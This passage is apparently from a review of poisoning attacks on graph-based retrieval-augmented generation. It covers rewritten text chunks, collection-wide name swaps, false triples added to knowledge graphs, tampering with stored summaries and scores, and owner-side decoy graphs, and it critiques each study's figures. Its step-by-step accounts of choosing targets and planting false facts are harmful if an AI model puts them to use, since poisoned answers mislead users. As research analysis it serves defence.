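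### How much a graph changes when nobody edits the text

Wen and colleagues found a Jaccard similarity of only 0.16 between the relations extracted before and after the edits, but some of that difference is probably ordinary variation between runs. In the larger document, a page on the Russo-Ukrainian War, the retention rates imply that about 274 of the 379 original relations disappeared, more than four for every changed word, and about 285 new ones appeared. Changing a pronoun can affect several relations, but few pronouns affect that many. Still, one changed word might alter everything the model writes for a chunk, because the model lists all the chunk's entities and relations in one pass.

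*ATOM* (Lairgi, Moncla and colleagues, 2025) measured how much extraction varies between runs when the text is not edited. GPT-4.1 extracted dated facts from the opening paragraphs of New York Times articles three times, with the temperature (the setting for randomness) at zero. The second and third runs had Jaccard similarities of 0.21 and 0.22 with the first. For sentences that each stated a single fact, the similarities were 0.55 and 0.53.

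| Comparison | Jaccard similarity of relations |
|---|---|
| Same news paragraphs extracted again, no edits | 0.21–0.22 |
| Universal attack, GraphRAG, *The Little Prince* | 0.21 |
| Universal attack, GraphRAG, war page | 0.16 |
| Universal attack, LightRAG, *The Little Prince* | 0.14 |
| Universal attack, LightRAG, war page | 0.08 |

The comparison is only suggestive because Lairgi and colleagues used a different program, and their facts included start and end dates, which give two runs more ways to disagree. Extraction is much more consistent in other settings. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports similarities of 0.79 and 0.89 for claims extracted repeatedly from the same text, though that text was a model's written reasoning and yielded only about 25 claims.

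Setting the temperature to zero does not stop extraction from varying between runs. Amirmoshiri, Sahneh and Jangjou (2026), in *From Document Silos to Process Intelligence*, built a graph from a drug company's development reports. Extracting one document twice gave 94 and 91 entities at their normal setting, and 83 and 86 at zero. Although the counts were close, the entities' descriptions and attached passages differed. They suspect that the service running the model causes the remaining variation, and that extraction in several steps magnifies it.

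Some of the apparent change is only a change of name. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) had a model repeatedly write down what it knew about ancient Babylon. Of the 1,060 entities that appeared in the first run but not the second, 152 had a near-identical match under a slightly different name. If a graph calls the bridge "Varlo Bridge" in one run and "the Varlo Bridge" in the next, no information is lost, but a comparison by exact name counts all of the bridge's relations as lost.

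The missing control is a second graph built from the same clean text. If G₁ and G₂ are the two clean graphs and G* is the graph from the edited text, the damage from the edits is J(G₁, G₂) − J(G₁, G*), where J is the Jaccard similarity. With J(G₁, G*) at 0.16, the edits would account for a drop of only 0.09 if J(G₁, G₂) were 0.25, but 0.64 if it were 0.8. *Reliable Graph-RAG for Codebases* (2026) recommends repeating the indexing several times under identical settings and reporting the spread, which would also show whether one pair of clean graphs is typical.

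The number of nodes fell in all four graphs, although Wen and colleagues expect the edits to split entities and so add nodes. It fell from 347 to 327 in GraphRAG's graph of the war page, and from 163 to 131 in LightRAG's graph of *The Little Prince*. Missing entities would fit these counts better than split ones. The extracting model may not recognize a phrase such as "the young engineer" as an entity, in which case the facts about her would drop out of the graph instead of moving to a second node.

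### Nine lost answers

The fall in accuracy is better evidence of the attack's effect than the overlap between the graphs, because a correct answer does not depend on how names are spelled in the graph. Wen and colleagues wrote 20 to 30 questions per document, and every accuracy they report for this attack is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that they used 20 questions here. If so, the fall from 95% to 50% would be a drop from 19 correct answers to 10.

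A drop of nine correct answers is too large to attribute to chance in the choice of questions, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Ten correct answers out of 20 are consistent with a true accuracy of about 30% to 70%. The attack was tuned using even smaller differences. Equal weights in the scoring formula gave 55% accuracy and the chosen weights gave 50%, a difference of one answer.

The synonym attack is a partial control because Wen and colleagues had to rebuild the graph after it too. GraphRAG then gave two fewer correct answers and LightRAG one fewer, so rebuilding probably accounts for a loss of one or two answers at most. Most of the loss under the universal attack therefore probably comes from the edits. This assumes that the synonym attack changed a similar number of words.

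Changing two words per chunk spoiled nearly half the answers, which would be harder to explain if the answering model also read the chunks. In the paper's description of the pipeline, the model answers from community summaries alone, as in global search, which would make the system more dependent on the graph than local search is. The paper did not test flat retrieval on the edited text. Flat retrieval would probably have answered most of the questions as before, because the edits leave nearly all the wording unchanged. If it did, this would be the clearest case in the research of a graph turning harmless edits into wrong answers.

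### Rewriting the passages around one entity

The targeted attack aims to make the system give a chosen false answer to a particular question. A language model picks a target entity from the question, such as the Varlo Bridge, and the method then looks for the community in which that entity has the most influence:

V = (1 + D)(1 + C) / log(1 + L)

D is the entity's degree centrality in the community, and C is its betweenness centrality, which measures how often the entity lies on the shortest path between two others. L is the length of the community's summary. GraphRAG puts each entity in one community per level, so the score in effect determines which level of the hierarchy is chosen. The penalty for long summaries is mild, as increasing the length from 100 to 1,000 words lowers the score by a third.

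The method then collects the text chunks that mention the target entity, its direct neighbours and the relations among them. For the Varlo Bridge, these would include Reyl's biography, because Reyl is a neighbour. It ranks the chunks by a weighted sum of three values: how central the chunk's entity is among these neighbours (0.5), how similar the chunk is to the question (0.3) and how emotive its tone is (0.2). GPT-4o rewrites the top-ranked chunks to change facts or tone while keeping the style.

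The attack succeeded on 93.1% of questions about *The Little Prince*, 89.5% of those about a page on the 2007–2008 financial crisis and 91.2% of those about a page on Japan's asset price bubble. These rates are about 20 percentage points higher than PoisonedRAG's on the same documents. Inserting emotive words into the text succeeded on 14% to 18% of questions. The attack's reported rates may be averages over several runs, because a single run of 20 to 30 questions could give 93.1% only if 27 of 29 attempts succeeded, and could not give 89.5% or 91.2%.

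Success depended strongly on the number of rewritten chunks:

| Chunks rewritten | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% |
| 2 | 81.3% |
| 3 | 91.2% |

Making more than three edits added little. One likely reason is that long documents repeat their important facts, so a single edit leaves a true statement elsewhere, while three usually remove or outnumber the true statements. In the Varlo archive, only the biography mentions Porto, so one edit there would remove the true answer from the collection. The attacker would not need to add a competing relation, supporting relations or a story about a correction.

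For the same reason, the high success rate is weak evidence about graphs. Flat retrieval would also give the false answer if it fetched the rewritten passage. The graph may help the attacker find the right passage, particularly for a two-hop question, where the important passage may not resemble the question. The tests of the ranking support this only slightly. Ranking only by graph position succeeded on 65.3% of questions, and ranking only by similarity to the question succeeded on 58.2%, a difference of about two questions. Weighting all three values equally gave 89.8%, within one question of the result with the chosen weights.

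The edits to the two Wikipedia pages were also fairly large, averaging 325 and 334 changed words. If the published page lengths are character counts, each page has only 7,000 to 8,000 words, so the average edit covers more than 4% of the page and three chunks make up about a third of it. A human editor watching the page would have a fair chance of noticing.

The method also relies on centrality measures from a graph that its attacker is not supposed to see, which is why Chen and colleagues excluded it from their comparison. A substitute graph built from the same page would share few exact relations with the real one if extraction varies as much as Lairgi and colleagues found. The most central entities should vary less, since the text mentions them most often, so the method might still choose useful passages. Nobody has tested it with a substitute graph. The method is less practical against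 a large private collection, where the attacker might control one page and never see the others.

### Swapping names across a whole collection

LogicPoison works without access to the graph. Xiao and colleagues reason that a few hubs, meaning entities with very many links, keep a graph connected, and that the entities a text mentions most often tend to become hubs. The attacker can therefore find hubs by counting how often the text mentions each entity.

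The first part of the attack uses ordinary name-recognition software to sort names into 18 types, such as people, organisations, places and dates, and selects the most frequent 5% of each type. The second part has a language model list the entities each target question depends on, and adds those that occur in the collection. The attacker then arranges the selected names of each type in a circle and replaces every mention of each with the next name in the circle. A person becomes another person and a city another city, so the sentences still read normally.

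Xiao and colleagues tested the attack against GraphRAG, HippoRAG 2 and GFM-RAG on three sets of multi-hop questions. GFM-RAG uses a neural network trained on many graphs to decide which documents are relevant. The table shows the success rates with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model. An attack counted as a success if a language model judged that the response did not match the correct answer.

| Questions | Distinct names in the collection | GraphRAG | GFM-RAG |
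|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 71,508 | 92.2% | 78.0% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 41,505 | 95.6% | 76.0% |
| MuSiQue | 73,000 | 97.0% | 93.4% |

Each part of the attack was nearly as effective alone as both were together. On 2WikiMultihopQA with GraphRAG, swapping frequent names succeeded on 93.2% of questions, swapping names from the questions on 91.4%, and doing both on 95.6%. Xiao and colleagues attribute GFM-RAG's greater resistance to its neural network, which treats the graph as noisy evidence.

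Xiao and colleagues also measured how often the system retrieved every entity needed for a chain of more than two entities. The rate fell from 87.13% to 2.59% on HippoRAG 2 and from 80.30% to 4.89% on GFM-RAG. Before the attack, about 13% of chains on HippoRAG 2 and 20% on GFM-RAG were already incomplete. Some answers to those questions were presumably wrong too, so the attack did not cause all the failures in the table. The paper does not give error rates on clean text, which would show how many failures the attack caused.

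LogicPoison adds no text, but its edits are extensive. It changes the most frequent 5 per cent of names, about 2,100 to 3,650 per collection. Xiao and colleagues compare PoisonedRAG's 296,813 planted tokens with zero for LogicPoison, but do not count the words that LogicPoison changes. The attacker must also be able to rewrite every document, which would usually take a break-in or an insider.

### Whether swapped names break the graph

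The attack replaces every mention of a name. A consistent replacement leaves the graph's connections intact under different names, although Xiao and colleagues describe the attack as severing them.

Suppose the Varlo archive also says that Lena Dorn designed the Tarn Viaduct and studied in Turin. The attacker swaps one pair of names throughout the archive:

| Names swapped | What the archive now says about the Varlo Bridge | Answer to question A |
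|---|---|---|
| Reyl and Dorn | Dorn designed it, and Dorn studied in Porto | Porto (correct) |
| Porto and Turin | Reyl designed it, and Reyl studied in Turin | Turin (wrong) |
| Varlo Bridge and Tarn Viaduct | Dorn designed it, and Dorn studied in Turin | Turin (wrong) |

Swapping the person in the middle does not change the answer, because her name changes in both places. The answer is wrong only if the swap changes the entity where the question starts or the one where it ends. In each case, the archive still has a complete path from the bridge to a city.

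The same point undermines the mathematical argument for the attack. Xiao and colleagues cite the finding that a network with a few large hubs falls apart when it loses them. They measure how well the graph is connected by the largest eigenvalue of its adjacency matrix A, which records the links between entities. Renaming the entities turns A into PAPᵀ, where P is the matrix that reorders them. This matrix has the same eigenvalues as A, and every hub keeps the same number of links.

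The paper's worked example has the same problem. A question asks for the birthplace of the director of *Gaby: A True Story*, who is Luis Mandoki, born in Mexico City. The attack replaces Mandoki with Quentin Tarantino, and the system answers Knoxville, Tarantino's real birthplace. If the attacker had replaced every mention, Mandoki's page would say that Tarantino came from Mexico City, and the system would still give the correct answer unless the attacker had also swapped the cities. The model may have answered from its own knowledge of Tarantino, or the replacement may have missed some mentions.

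Missed mentions could damage the links. If the software replaces "Ana Reyl" but not "Reyl" or "the Varlo engineer", the biography ends up with two names for one person. The extracting model may then split her into two entities or attach her studies to Dorn. Xiao and colleagues do not report how often this happened. Their measure of complete chains can't show it either, because they look for the original entities and could count a complete chain under new names as missing.

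Results on flat retrieval also suggest that much of the harm has little to do with graphs. With five passages per question and no graph, the attack succeeded on 87% to 93% of questions on average, depending on the share of names swapped. If Turin replaces Porto throughout the collection, any system that relies on those passages will give the wrong city.

To test whether the attack broke the graph's links or only changed its names, the researchers could apply the same swaps to the names in each question and its correct answer, then ask the question again. If accuracy returned to its level before the attack, the links would be intact.

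## Tampering with the graph itself

Planted or edited text reaches a graph only through the model that extracts relations, which may miss a false relation or record it differently. An attacker who can write to the graph directly avoids this problem. Researchers studied such attackers before graph-based question answering with language models became common.

Early attacks targeted knowledge graph embeddings, models that represent each entity and relation as a vector and use the vectors to predict missing triples. TransE, for example, learns vectors such that the head plus the relation is close to the tail. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, lowered the scores of chosen facts by adding or deleting other triples before training. On WN18, a graph of word meanings, they deleted one triple per chosen fact, and TransE then ranked the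 right entity in its top ten for 26% of those facts, down from 70%. On FB15K, a part of Freebase where entities have more links, deleting four triples per fact reduced the share only from 49% to 37%. Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, exploited patterns that the models learn, such as symmetry. If a model treats "worked with" as symmetric, adding (Ivo Brell, worked with, Ana Reyl) raises its score for Reyl having worked with Brell, which pushes her real colleague down the ranking. *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024), by several of the researchers who later wrote *RAG Safety*, uses logical rules to find the triples that matter most to the graph as a whole.

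An embedding blends a false triple with everything else the graph records about an entity, so the embeddings of entities with many links are hard to change. A system that gives triples to a language model as text doesn't blend them, so one false triple can change the answer if the retriever finds it, even when the entity has hundreds of true links.

### Attaching wrong answers to the right path

The attack by Zhao and colleagues adds wrong answers to the end of the path that a question follows. GPT-4 proposes plausible wrong answers, and the attacker matches them to entities already in the graph until there are five. A smaller model trained on the graph then suggests relation paths for the question. The attacker follows each path from the entity in the question up to the last relation, then adds triples there that lead to the false answers.

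Question A asks where the designer of the Varlo Bridge studied, and the model would suggest the relation path (designed by, studied in). The attacker follows "designed by" from the bridge to Ana Reyl and adds (Ana Reyl, studied in, Ghent) if the graph already contains Ghent. The true triple about Porto stays in the graph.

The attack uses four triples for each false answer. A bridge with one designer does not have enough plausible connections for all four, so the attacker picks random entities as go-betweens. The graph might then record that a river designed the bridge and that the river studied in Ghent. A retriever that follows relations could still find this chain, but a human editor would probably delete it immediately. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many of their triples were made this way.

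The researchers tested the attack on 1,628 questions from WebQSP and 3,531 from CWQ, both built on Freebase. The 20 false triples per question made up about 0.5% of the graph around it. As a control, they took true triples about the question's entity and replaced the entity at the other end with a random one. The F1 scores in the table measure how well the system's list of answers matches the list of correct ones, not word overlap.

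| System | WebQSP, no attack | WebQSP, random false triples | WebQSP, attack | CWQ, no attack | CWQ, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70.3 | 67.4 | 38.1 | 54.9 | 36.5 |
| GCR | 71.1 | 70.1 | 63.9 | 52.3 | 46.9 |
| G-retriever | 52.4 | 52.2 | 46.3 | Not tested | Not tested |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.9 | 66.1 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 41.8 |

The random triples did little harm, so most of the damage came from where the attacker put the false triples, not how many there were. Random faults can still do harm in large enough numbers. In *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026), several graph retrievers got worse as the ratio of injected faults, such as plausible false triples, rose from 0.1 to 0.5. A system that went back to the source text when the graph's evidence was insufficient stayed nearly stable. The four systems in Zhao and colleagues' study have no source text to go back to.

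A system's F1 can fall even when it still finds the right answer. If a system answers question A with Porto and three false cities, it has found every correct answer, but its F1 is 40% because only a quarter of its answers are correct. RoG's results on WebQSP show a similar pattern. The share of its answers that were correct fell from 74% to 34%, while the share of correct answers that it found fell only from 76% to 64%. Still, RoG ranked one of the attacker's answers first on 43% of the WebQSP questions, compared with 19% for SubgraphRAG, 15% for G-retriever and 14% for GCR.

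### What the answering model rejects

Zhao and colleagues examined retrieval separately from answer generation in RoG and SubgraphRAG. Both systems retrieved at least one false triple for over 90% of the questions, but their language models often left the false answers out. On CWQ, SubgraphRAG gave a false answer to only about half of the questions for which it had retrieved a false triple.

One CWQ question asks which languages people speak in the place that appointed Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, to office. The attack added five false answers, and RoG retrieved paths to all of them. RoG answered Italian, German, French and Spanish, leaving out Portuguese and Dutch. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models filter the evidence using what they already know, but it is hard to see what knowledge would rule out Portuguese in Chile and accept Italian. Models would presumably reject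 even less false evidence from a private graph, because they have no knowledge of their own to check it against.

GCR lost only about 10% of its F1 on each question set, whereas RoG lost 46% on WebQSP and 34% on CWQ. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because RoG uses the same specialised model to propose paths and give the final answer, while GCR has a general-purpose model, GPT-3.5, choose among the proposed answers. The second model gives GCR another chance to drop a false candidate.

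Their own data suggest that this can't be the whole explanation. With RoG's retrieved evidence, GPT-3.5's F1 fell from 56.5 to 36.2 under attack, a loss of 36%. GCR uses the same model to choose answers and lost much less, so much of its protection probably comes from the earlier retrieval step. RoG collects every chain of triples that fits its relation path, so it retrieves the false answers at the end of the path along with the true one. GCR's small model writes out a limited number of paths, and a false answer gets through only if the model generates the path that leads to it.

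The attack may also work unusually well against RoG because Zhao and colleagues used RoG's own published model to suggest relation paths, so the false triples lay on the paths that RoG would look for. An attacker who did not know which system was in use might choose different paths and do less harm.

They also conclude that models with better skills on knowledge graphs are easier to mislead, because the specialised model's F1 fell the most among the six models they tried in RoG. This is weak evidence that training on a graph makes a model easier to mislead. The specialised model's F1 fell by 46%, compared with 36% to 44% for the others, and was still the highest of the six under attack. The share of its top answers that were correct fell by 39%, a smaller fall than for four of the other five models, including GPT-4 at 47%.

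Each question had its own piece of Freebase, so the tests do not show how well the false triples would work in the whole graph. The size of the rest of the graph should matter little for RoG and GCR, which search outward from the entity in the question. G-retriever and SubgraphRAG rank triples against one another, so false triples would have to outrank more triples in a larger graph. The full attack on WebQSP would need up to 32,560 edits, which the editors of a public graph would be more likely to notice than 20.

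### Hop-decayed influence

Text-built graphs come with derived structures, such as summaries and ranking scores, which an attacker could alter without touching any document. The attack by Park and colleagues does this after indexing. To decide where to tamper, it gives each entity v a score called hop-decayed influence:

Influence(v) = Σ λ^d(s, v), summed over the expected questions and the entities s that each question names

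Here d(s, v) is the number of hops between s and v, and λ is a decay factor, set to 0.5. An entity named in a question gets 1 point from that question, an entity one hop away gets 0.5, and an entity two hops away gets 0.25. Entities more than four hops away get nothing.

Suppose the attacker expects three questions about the Varlo archive. Question A and question B (what else the bridge's designer built) both name the bridge, and the third, about who built the Osk Lighthouse, names the lighthouse.

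| Entity | From question A | From question B | From the lighthouse question | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varlo Bridge | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Ana Reyl | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Osk Lighthouse | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.5 |
| The river | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| The toll company | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| Porto | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The bridge rightly ranks first, since two of the three questions start there. The river scores higher than Porto, even though no question needs the river and Porto is the answer to question A. The score depends on how close an entity is to where the questions start, not on which links lead to the answers.

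The attacker then tampers with the highest-scoring entities. The attacker can insert false statements into their summaries, or add edges that connect them to unrelated entities and so give the search false paths to follow. The attacker can also rewrite stored scores so that the top-ranked entities drop and middling ones rise to the top.

Park and colleagues tested the attack on GraphRAG and HippoRAG 2 with two sets of multi-hop questions, and compared it with GRAGPoison and PoisonedRAG. For each setting, the table gives the most effective of the three kinds of tampering. This was adding edges in the first three settings and rewriting scores in the last.

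| System and questions | Structures altered | Success rate | GRAGPoison | PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, HotpotQA | 300 of 6,328 (4.7%) | 91.7% | 85.6% | 80.7% |
| GraphRAG, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 450 of 9,328 (4.8%) | 88.2% | 88.7% | 80.4% |
| HippoRAG 2, HotpotQA | 330 of 440,020 (0.075%) | 88.2% | 86.3% | 81.5% |
| HippoRAG 2, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 49 of 311,419 (0.016%) | 94.4% | 87.2% | 85.9% |

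The paper's abstract highlights the smallest share, 0.016%, but in GraphRAG the attacker had to alter about one structure in 21. The paper also reports a 91.69% success rate for altering 0.1% of GraphRAG's structures on HotpotQA, but 0.1% would be about six structures, not 300.

The 94.4% success rate probably covers far fewer than the 1,000 questions in the sample. The attack altered 49 structures and reportedly affected 6.00 questions per structure, or 294 in all. Every successful attack changes an answer, so at most 294 attacks succeeded. At a 94.4% success rate, the attack targeted at most 311 questions.

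It is also unclear which scores the attacker rewrote in that setting. Park and colleagues describe HippoRAG 2 as relying on precomputed PageRank scores, whereas Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, who built the system, describe a PageRank calculation that starts afresh from each question. It is also unclear whether hop-decayed influence mattered there, because the score attack, according to the paper's formula, targets the entities with the highest stored scores, which need not have the highest influence.

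### Whether write access is worth having

Park and colleagues' attacker could write to the database but did not do much better than GRAGPoison, which only adds documents, even though write access should be a large advantage. GRAGPoison did better in one of the four settings and was at most about seven points behind in the others. Tampering with the index leaves the documents clean, so someone who checks them will find nothing wrong. But rebuilding the index from those documents would remove the damage, whereas planted documents would poison the new index too.

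The experiments also give only limited evidence that derived structures are a new weakness. The edges added in the structure attack connect ordinary entities, so they closely resemble the false triples that Zhao and colleagues insert. Summaries are more specific to graphs built from text, but corrupting them in GraphRAG succeeded on only 48.5% of the HotpotQA questions, compared with 91.7% for adding edges. This is possibly because community reports take up only a tenth of the prompt in local search, though Park and colleagues do not specify which kind of search they used.

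Liang and colleagues measured a reach of 2.3 to 3.4 questions per relation for GRAGPoison, which contradicts Park and colleagues' claim that attacks on individual facts cannot have a reach above one. Park and colleagues' own figures for PoisonedRAG on GraphRAG are also above one.

### Owners who poison their own graphs

Owners can use the same kind of tampering against thieves. *Making Theft Useless* describes AURA, a system for companies whose knowledge graph someone might copy and run in private. AURA fills the graph with false facts that only the owner can filter out. Watermarks would not help, because the owner never sees the thief's output. Encrypting the whole graph would protect it, but the system would have to decrypt large parts of it for every question.

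AURA starts by choosing the smallest set of entities that touches every relation, called a minimum vertex cover. In the Varlo graph, the bridge and Ana Reyl are enough, since each of the five relations involves at least one of them. An exact solver took nearly an hour to find this set for 150,000 entities and failed at 180,000, so AURA uses an approximate method for larger graphs.

AURA prepares two kinds of false facts for each chosen entity. For the first, an embedding model, like those that Zhang and colleagues attacked, picks a plausible but false endpoint for an existing relation, such as Ghent as the place where Reyl studied. For the second, a language model generates a false entity, and AURA copies all the real entity's relations to it. For example, an invented Ivo Brell would have designed the bridge, built the lighthouse and studied in Porto. This would mislead someone who asked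 who designed the bridge, but not someone who asked question A, because Brell also studied in Porto.

AURA tests each candidate on a set of questions and keeps the one that changes the answers most, measured by the distance between the embeddings of the old and new answers. Choosing candidates at random instead reduced the harm by 10% to 15%.

Finally, AURA gives every entity and relation, true or false, an encrypted tag that records whether it is real, stored in a field with an inconspicuous name such as "remark". The owner's system decrypts the tags of whatever it retrieves and drops the false items before the language model sees them. The encryption has to be randomised, because otherwise the graph would contain only two distinct tags and a thief could use them to separate the true facts from the false ones. The paper's security proof assumes randomised encryption, but the paper specifies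 only the AES algorithm, not the setting that would provide this property.

The researchers simulated a thief's system using four graphs and four language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system retrieved at least one false item for every question, and 94.3% to 95.6% of previously correct answers became wrong. With Microsoft's GraphRAG, the range was 91.9% to 92.8%. The 5.3% that the abstract calls accuracy is the share of previously correct answers that stayed correct.

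On MetaQA, a set of questions about films, 56.6% of the spoiled answers mixed the correct fact with a false one, 24.7% were entirely wrong, and in 18.7% of cases the model declined to answer. A thief who knew the subject could sometimes pick out the true part of a mixed answer, though perhaps not reliably enough for the graph to be worth stealing.

AURA added 252,145 false triples to MetaQA's 134,741 true ones, although the paper describes the number of false facts as small. Most of the false triples must come from copied entities, since each copy adds one false triple for every link of the original. About two thirds of the stolen graph was false, compared with about 0.5% in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Unsurprisingly, every search found a false item, and the results are poor evidence of what an outsider could do with a few edits.

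A thief who suspects that a stolen graph contains false triples can try to remove them. Two standard methods for finding anomalies, one based on the graph's structure and the other on meaning, detected 4.1% and 3.3% of the false triples. A less realistic test gave the thief a TransE model trained on the original clean graph. This model removed 19.8% of the false triples, and the share of spoiled answers fell from 94.7% to 82.3%.

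Owners with the key got the same answers as from the clean graph in every test. Total response time rose by 1% to 3% on three of the graphs and by 14% on WebQSP, the largest. The identical answers depend on the test system fetching all relevant evidence before filtering it. Many systems fetch only a fixed number of items. If a system fetched the ten highest-ranked triples and two thirds were false, filtering would leave only three or four, and some true facts that the clean graph would have supplied would be missing.

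The owner would have a bigger problem with a graph built from text, because GraphRAG merges descriptions and summarises whole communities. If a summary mixed true and false facts about Reyl, no tag could separate them. The owner would have to build the summaries from the clean graph and keep them out of the copy a thief might take.

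## Does the graph amplify or dampen a small injection?

Researchers can test whether a graph makes a small injection stronger or weaker by planting the same text in a graph-based system and a flat retrieval system. Attacks on the graph itself don't allow this comparison, because flat retrieval has no triples or ranking scores to change. Few researchers have run the test. He points out that most answers have come from comparing separate papers, which differ in their systems, questions and definitions of success.

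Of the three things that "amplify" can mean, the evidence is best on whether the same text does more harm in a graph.

### The same text with and without a graph

Chen and colleagues inserted the text of each attack into a flat retrieval system and three graph-based ones, and judged all the answers by the same rule. The table gives average success rates over their three question sets.

| Attack | Flat retrieval | Best result on a graph-based system |
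|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 79.8% | 45.6% (HippoRAG 2) |
| CorruptRAG | 79.9% | 57.8% (LightRAG, local search) |
| GRAGPoison | 79.5% | 53.8% (GraphRAG, local search) |
| KEPo, linked histories | 80.8% | 73.1% (GraphRAG, local search) |

The attacks perform almost identically on flat retrieval. Five attacks, counting both versions of KEPo, were tested with three question sets and five kinds of graph search, and in all 75 comparisons the attack succeeded more often on flat retrieval than on the graph. This includes GRAGPoison and KEPo, which were designed for graphs. The gap doesn't seem to result from weaker graph systems making more mistakes of their own. On questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack, the highest average success rate on a graph was 63.5%, while the averages on flat retrieval were between 74.3% and 79.0%.

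The size of the gap depends on the questions. On MuSiQue, linked KEPo succeeded on 86.1% of questions with flat retrieval and 83.9% with GraphRAG's local search, so the graph gave almost no protection. On the questions about novels, the rates were 84.3% and 71.2%.

Liang and colleagues report a better result for the attacker. Averaged over their four question sets, GRAGPoison succeeded on 84.4% of questions against GraphRAG, while PoisonedRAG succeeded on 81.7% against flat retrieval. But they did not test GRAGPoison's text in the flat system. When Chen and colleagues did, it succeeded on 87.9% of the MuSiQue questions, compared with 80.2% in GraphRAG's local search. GRAGPoison therefore seems to recover most of the success rate that an attacker loses because of the graph, without doing more harm than the same text could do in a system with no graph.

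These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the graph because the systems also differ in how much genuine text they give the model. The comparisons also cover only added text, not edits like those of Wen and colleagues, which probably harm a graph more.

### GRAGPoison in other researchers' tests

Published success rates for GRAGPoison on GraphRAG and its simplified version range from about 7% to 98%, depending on the questions and the kind of search. The attack's designers report 76% to 96% in their main tests, Park and colleagues measured 86% and 89%, and Chen and colleagues measured averages of 53.8% in local search and 10.7% in global search. Each group also ran PoisonedRAG on the same questions and scored it the same way, so the difference between the two attacks is easier to compare across studies than the rates themselves.

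| Study | System | GRAGPoison | PoisonedRAG | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | GraphRAG, local | 76–96% | 58–68% | +17 to +32 |
| Park and colleagues | GraphRAG | 86–89% | 80–81% | +5 to +8 |
| Chen and colleagues | GraphRAG, local | 54% | 40% | +14 |
| Chen and colleagues | GraphRAG, global | 11% | 11% | 0 |
| Liang and colleagues | LightRAG | 77–95% | 57–63% | +15 to +32 |
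| Chen and colleagues | LightRAG, local | 49% | 33% | +16 |
| Chen and colleagues | LightRAG, global | 37% | 27% | +10 |
| He | LightRAG | 15% | 22% | −7 |
| Park and colleagues | HippoRAG 2 | 86–87% | 81–86% | +1 to +5 |
| Chen and colleagues | HippoRAG 2 | 47% | 46% | +1 |
| Chen and colleagues | Flat retrieval | 80% | 80% | 0 |

On HippoRAG 2, Park and colleagues report success rates 36 to 40 points higher than Chen and colleagues do for both attacks, but both groups found GRAGPoison only slightly ahead of the other attack. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from the questions they asked and what they counted as success, since a faulty reproduction of GRAGPoison would have changed the results for only that attack. GRAGPoison's small advantage is also plausible because its supporting relations are meant to exploit GraphRAG's ranking by degree, and HippoRAG 2 ranks passages by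 a different method.

Chen and colleagues may have measured lower rates than the attack's designers partly because they defined success much more strictly. Liang and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success.

The choice of questions matters at least as much. Two studies tested GRAGPoison on MuSiQue with the same simplified software, nano-GraphRAG, and it succeeded on 80.2% of questions in the first and 92.5% in the second. The first study's average over all three of its question sets is only 53.8%, because the attack succeeded on 52.4% of the questions about novels and 28.7% of the medical ones. GRAGPoison works by falsifying a link to an entity that the question doesn't name, such as the bridge's designer in question A. The medical question about rectal cancer names its subject and asks for a list of tests, so it has no unnamed intermediate entity to replace.

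Chen and colleagues also planted different text. They describe GRAGPoison as closed-source and rebuilt it from the paper, although the published version links to the code. They planted one text per target question, whereas GRAGPoison's designers planted three versions of each false relation and five supporting texts, spread over different chunks. If the rebuilt attack had no supporting relations, it should have lost 40 to 60 points, which is hard to reconcile with 80.2% on MuSiQue. They more likely joined the pieces into one text, which the designers' own test suggests would lower the result by about four points.

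The 10.7% in global search is a new result and doesn't contradict the original ones, because Liang and colleagues focused on local search.

He is the only researcher in the table who found GRAGPoison's approach less effective than planted passages, and he had registered the opposite prediction before running any attack. The difference is 11 questions out of 150, which could be chance, but he did not find the large advantage that its designers measured on the same software. Questions about single values in building guidance may be a poor target for an attack that relies on chains of links.

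### One false link and several questions

GRAGPoison's reach of 2.3 to 3.4 questions per relation is the main evidence that one false item can spoil several answers. Much of that reach depends on the questions, not on how the system stores its evidence. If N questions each need L links and use R different relations in total, the average relation is used in N × L / R questions. In the Varlo archive, questions A to E each need two links and use six relations in total, so the average relation is used in 10/6, or about 1.7, questions. An attacker can reach three questions by targeting the most used relation, "designed by".

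A false relation affects all of those questions only if the system retrieves it for each one. A graph makes this more likely because retrieval starts from the same node for every question that mentions the bridge. But flat retrieval might find the false claim nearly as often. A planted sentence that names Ivo Brell as the designer of the Varlo Bridge is about as similar to question A as to question B, so a flat system could retrieve it for both.

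Chen and colleagues showed that GRAGPoison's text works on flat retrieval, but they planted one text for each target, so their results don't show whether a single text could affect several questions. Liang and colleagues measured reach only on GraphRAG. To find out how much of the reach comes from the graph, someone would have to plant one shared text in a flat system and count the answers it corrupts.

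### Longer chains of links

Questions that need more links should be easier to spoil, because one false link is enough. Suppose each link in the graph is false with probability p, independently of the others, and that any false link leads to a wrong answer. A chain of L links is correct only if every link is, which has probability (1 − p)^L, so the chain fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)^L

If 5% of links are false, a question that depends on one link fails 5% of the time, one that depends on two fails 9.75%, and one that depends on three fails 14.3%. When the fraction of false links, p, is small, a question that depends on L links fails about L × p of the time. The same arithmetic would apply to a person looking up the facts in a library, so the added risk comes from multi-hop questions in general more than from graphs.

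Sharing links makes questions more likely to fail together, though it doesn't change these averages. Questions A and B share the "designed by" link, and each has a second link of its own. Both fail if the shared link is false (5%), or if it is true and both of the other links are false (95% × 5% × 5%, or 0.24%), for a total of 5.2%. Two unrelated two-hop questions would both fail only 0.95% of the time.

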